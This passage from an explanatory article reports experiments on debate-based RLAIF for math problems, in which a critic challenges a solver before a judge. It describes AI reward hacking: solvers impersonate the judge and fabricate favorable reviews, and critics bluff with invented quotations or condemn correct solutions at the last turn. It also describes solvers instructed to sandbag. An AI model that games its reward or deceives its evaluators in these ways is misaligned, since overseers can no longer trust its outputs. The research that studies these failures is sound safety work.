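2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
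4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in its favor. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six votes favor the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. In a longer variant, the solver writes a rebuttal to the critique and receives the same reward for the rebuttal as for the solution. The comparison condition, ordinary RLAIF, has no critic. To estimate how much the model could improve, one more run replaced the judge with the answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other runs used the answer key only for scoring.

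In their blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first response, as in the 2018 proposal.

### Measuring the judge

A rising reward can mean that solutions are improving or that the judge is getting easier to fool. To distinguish the two, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge separated correct solutions from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

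MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct ones that it rejects. Here is an invented example in which 70 of 100 solutions are correct throughout:

| | Before judge hacking | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
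| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The reward rises by a third although the solver is no better at mathematics. The fall in MCC reveals this, but calculating MCC requires an answer key.

In the actual experiment, without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined while its reward kept increasing. With a critic, the judge's MCC held up much longer, and the solver's accuracy leveled off near its peak.

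### The 45% figure

The report's headline result compares the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on new problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key raised the score from 72.63 to 77.30, a gain of 4.67 points. Adding a critic instead raised it to 74.74, a gain of 2.11 points, which is 45% of the gain from the answer key.

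The percentage is uncertain because the answer-key figure comes from a single run. The critic would have recovered 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The 2.11-point difference comes from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

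They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer with an answer key could stop ordinary RLAIF at its best point and lose only about two points compared with debate. Without a key, the developer sees only the reward and cannot tell when to stop, because the reward keeps rising as the solver gets worse.

However, the critic slows training. Only about half of each batch trains the solver, and Kenton and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable.

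### Tricks the solver learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its own solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge became less careful, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss gives a secretary nine letters to type during the day, in order, putting each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. Each of the first seven letters could then be either finished or still in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive later in the afternoon.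 If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing these over every possible pile gives 704.

After giving a wrong answer, the solver made up a review in which a critic found no flaws and a judge called the logic clean. The real judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer. There was no real critic to mention letter 9.

A critic could prevent this kind of success with very few words. In another problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and based its answer on an extreme case. The critic pointed out that this case was impossible, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge then rejected the answer.

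An experiment with a fifth as much training data suggests why tricks spread so easily. When the reward came from the answer key, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but this gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a way of fooling the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some. A model could therefore learn a trick from just a few problems on which the judge can be fooled, and then use it everywhere.

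Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

### Tricks the critic learned

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without word limits, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The successful result therefore depended on the word limit. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players. They also acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

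Even with the limit, the critic did not become an honest reviewer. It often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, but it also complained about harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned the same behavior whether it was told to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution.

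The judge's ability made a large difference. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold type and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. In Khan and colleagues' story debates, a program checked every quotation. The same check would have been possible here, since the solution was available as text.

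Adding a rebuttal improved the weakened judge's verdicts. The solver's rebuttals were no more honest than the critic's bluffs, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help. This is some evidence for the idea, proposed in 2018, that further rounds can make up for a weaker judge.

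### The same hacking with a different outcome

Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the solver replied to the critic, who then spoke last.

The solver's accuracy rose in every condition. With the small judge, debate did better than a solver alone and worse than training on the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. But in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no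 longer reply.

The solver could improve while the judge got worse because a judge that rejects most correct solutions can still accept them more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 20% of the correct solutions to a problem and 5% of the wrong ones. A correct solution then gets four times as much reward on average, so the solver still learns to be correct. This fails if the two rates become equal, because the reward then no longer depends on correctness. Kenton and colleagues saw the opposite error in ordinary RLAIF, where the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions.

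The two groups explain the critic's behavior differently. Kenton and colleagues attribute it to the task and the models. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognize correct solutions before training, so it had little to learn. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model worked on harder problems and still had to learn both to solve them and to criticize solutions.

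Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic gained only by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, had no reason to be honest, and spoke last. They expected the same behavior with other models and tasks. They are also cautious about their positive result, which comes from one run per condition, and say they worked harder on the debate instructions than on those for the comparison.

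The Google DeepMind results support much of the second explanation. In the main version of their game, the critic had the same incentive and the last word, and it took over there too when there were no word limits, so the limits are a likely reason for the difference. A cap of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, over three times as many as the Gemini critic was allowed. Neither group tested both word limits on both sets of problems, so the effect of harder problems remains unknown. Carro and colleagues consider both experiments promising for debate as a training method but call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

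Kenton and colleagues also disagree with Gould and colleagues about whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, using a frozen critic was no better than using none, and sometimes worse, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the solver and critic must train together. In Gould's experiment, an unoptimized critic was enough. Both findings may be right, because selecting the best of 10 or 20 solutions does little to exploit a fixed critic's mistakes, while long training lets the solver learn what the critic misses. But Kenton and colleagues describe their runs only briefly, and the two groups used different tasks.

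### Honesty when the critic must object

The solver in these newer games can choose its own answer, as both debaters could in 2018, but the critic cannot choose its side. If a solution is correct, the critic can earn a reward only by making the judge doubt it.

Suppose the judge would vote eight to zero for a correct solution. A critic that agrees earns nothing, while one that changes a single vote by complaining about the problem's wording earns 0.125. A false complaint that fails carries no penalty, so objecting never earns less than agreeing.

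Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, because only the solver's first response will be used. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and say the method is working correctly even if the critic lies. They are less happy with the capital letters and the demands that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw.

Their view would be easier to accept if the solver and critic were separate models. In this experiment a single network played both roles, so part of its training rewarded it for misleading the judge about correct solutions. It is unknown whether this makes it less honest as a solver. Kenton and colleagues scored only its final answers and left effects on deception to future work. Separate networks would avoid the problem but need twice the memory.

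Other rules could reward agreement. In the prompted experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the instructions told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing a critic whose objection the solver shows to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. At Google DeepMind, early runs that allowed a draw did no better than ordinary RLAIF, so just allowing agreement may not be enough.

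*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that learning from opposed debaters can be worse than learning from cooperating ones, and that small errors by the judge can disproportionately reduce what is learned. But cooperating debaters, such as a solver and a critic that earn the same reward, could both gain from fooling the judge.

One result is more favorable to the 2018 view of honesty. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. At first the solvers obeyed, though sometimes clumsily, as when one wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, they ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as the others, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This also happened without a critic, but the accuracy lasted longer with one. The test is mild, as the researchers say, because an instruction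 is easier to override than a learned goal that a model is trying to conceal.

### Whether training reached an equilibrium

Irving and colleagues had worried that training might go in cycles, with honest debaters losing the ability to catch lies. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved during the first quarter of training and the solver during the first 40%. After that, neither gained a consistent advantage, and no cycles appeared. The rules may have helped by requiring the critic to attack every time, so that it kept practicing that skill throughout training.

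A safety case based on debate would have to show that training finds strong strategies, not just that it settles down, and here the critic stopped improving early. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested what the critic could do when trained using an answer key. It learned to recognize correct solutions reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could apparently detect many errors that it could not get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

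The rules may make this harder than the original theory assumes. In the 2018 game, exposing one false claim can settle the debate. Here the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. A judge who accepts that a step is wrong may therefore still have to solve the problem alone, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate, where one side breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns probabilities to them. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

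### Debate or recursive reward modeling

A game with one solution and one critique is the shortest possible debate. It also fits Leike and colleagues' formula for two steps of recursive reward modeling, in which one agent proposes and another responds. In recursive reward modeling, however, the second agent has already learned to help an evaluator with a simpler task, whereas in debate it learns alongside the first agent and wins when the first agent loses.

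The Google DeepMind experiments included something close to each. A frozen critic resembles the helper that has finished training, and it did not prevent reward hacking. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the truth resembles the helper whose reward depends on being useful, and it learned slowly even with an answer key. Training the critic as an opponent worked. OpenAI's code critics learned to be helpful from people who knew where the bugs were. No such people exist for the tasks that recursive reward modeling is meant for, but an opponent's reward requires only a verdict on the solution.

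These experiments also don't include people in the game. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next, while people write the rules and audit the results. They think human judgments would be too slow for tasks in which one attempt can run to millions of tokens. They next aim to train on tasks without definite answers, such as writing and open-ended research. Because these tasks have no answer key, they suggest training with smaller models and scoring the results with a more powerful model that isn't used in the training.
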